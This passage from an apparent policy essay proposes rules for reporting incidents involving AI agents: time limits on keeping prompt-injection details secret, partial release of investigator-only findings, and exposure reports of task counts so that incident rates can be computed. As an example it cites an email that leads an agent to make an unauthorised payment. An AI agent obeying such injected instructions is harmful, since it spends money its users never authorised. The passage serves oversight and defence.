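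The restricted column also needs a time limit. The OECD's blog post describes the usual practice in security, which is that defenders can discuss a flaw widely if attackers already know it, but secrecy is safer until the flaw is repaired if few people know it. For prompt injection, waiting for a complete repair could mean keeping the text secret forever. A scheduled review after, say, six months would at least make someone justify further secrecy.

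Investigator-only fields create a different risk, because the public has to trust people whose evidence it can't see. Ezell and colleagues warn that regulators may lack the expertise to analyse these incidents and that private findings may never reach the public. They suggest partial releases or regular reports on trends. Publishing the verdict on each of the four tests, with its evidence rating, would be a useful minimum.

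### Exposure reports

To calculate an incident rate, firms would also have to report regularly how many tasks their agents ran, even when they had no incidents. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes the continuing exchange of safety information from formal notifications to an authority. Task counts fit better with the continuing exchange because they describe normal operation.

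Firms without incidents also have to report how many tasks they ran. Suppose ten firms each run a million delegated tasks in a year, and one firm has one incident. If only that firm reports its task count, the incident rate appears to be one in a million, when across all ten firms it is one in 10 million.

An exposure report also has to use the same categories as the incident record. If firms report 10 million delegated tasks in total, and six incidents in which an email leads to an unauthorised payment, the rate is 0.6 incidents per million tasks. But if only 200,000 of those tasks involved both outside email and the power to pay, the rate for them is 30 per million, which is the figure the wholesaler would want. The report should therefore divide its totals by entry channel, type of authority and number of hops, as defined in fields 1 to 4.

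Many firms will consider these totals commercially sensitive, because they reveal how much customers use a product. An independent body could collect exact figures and publish only sums across several firms. It would also need to check a sample of the firms' figures, since a vendor could make its product look safer by counting every trivial message between agents as a task.
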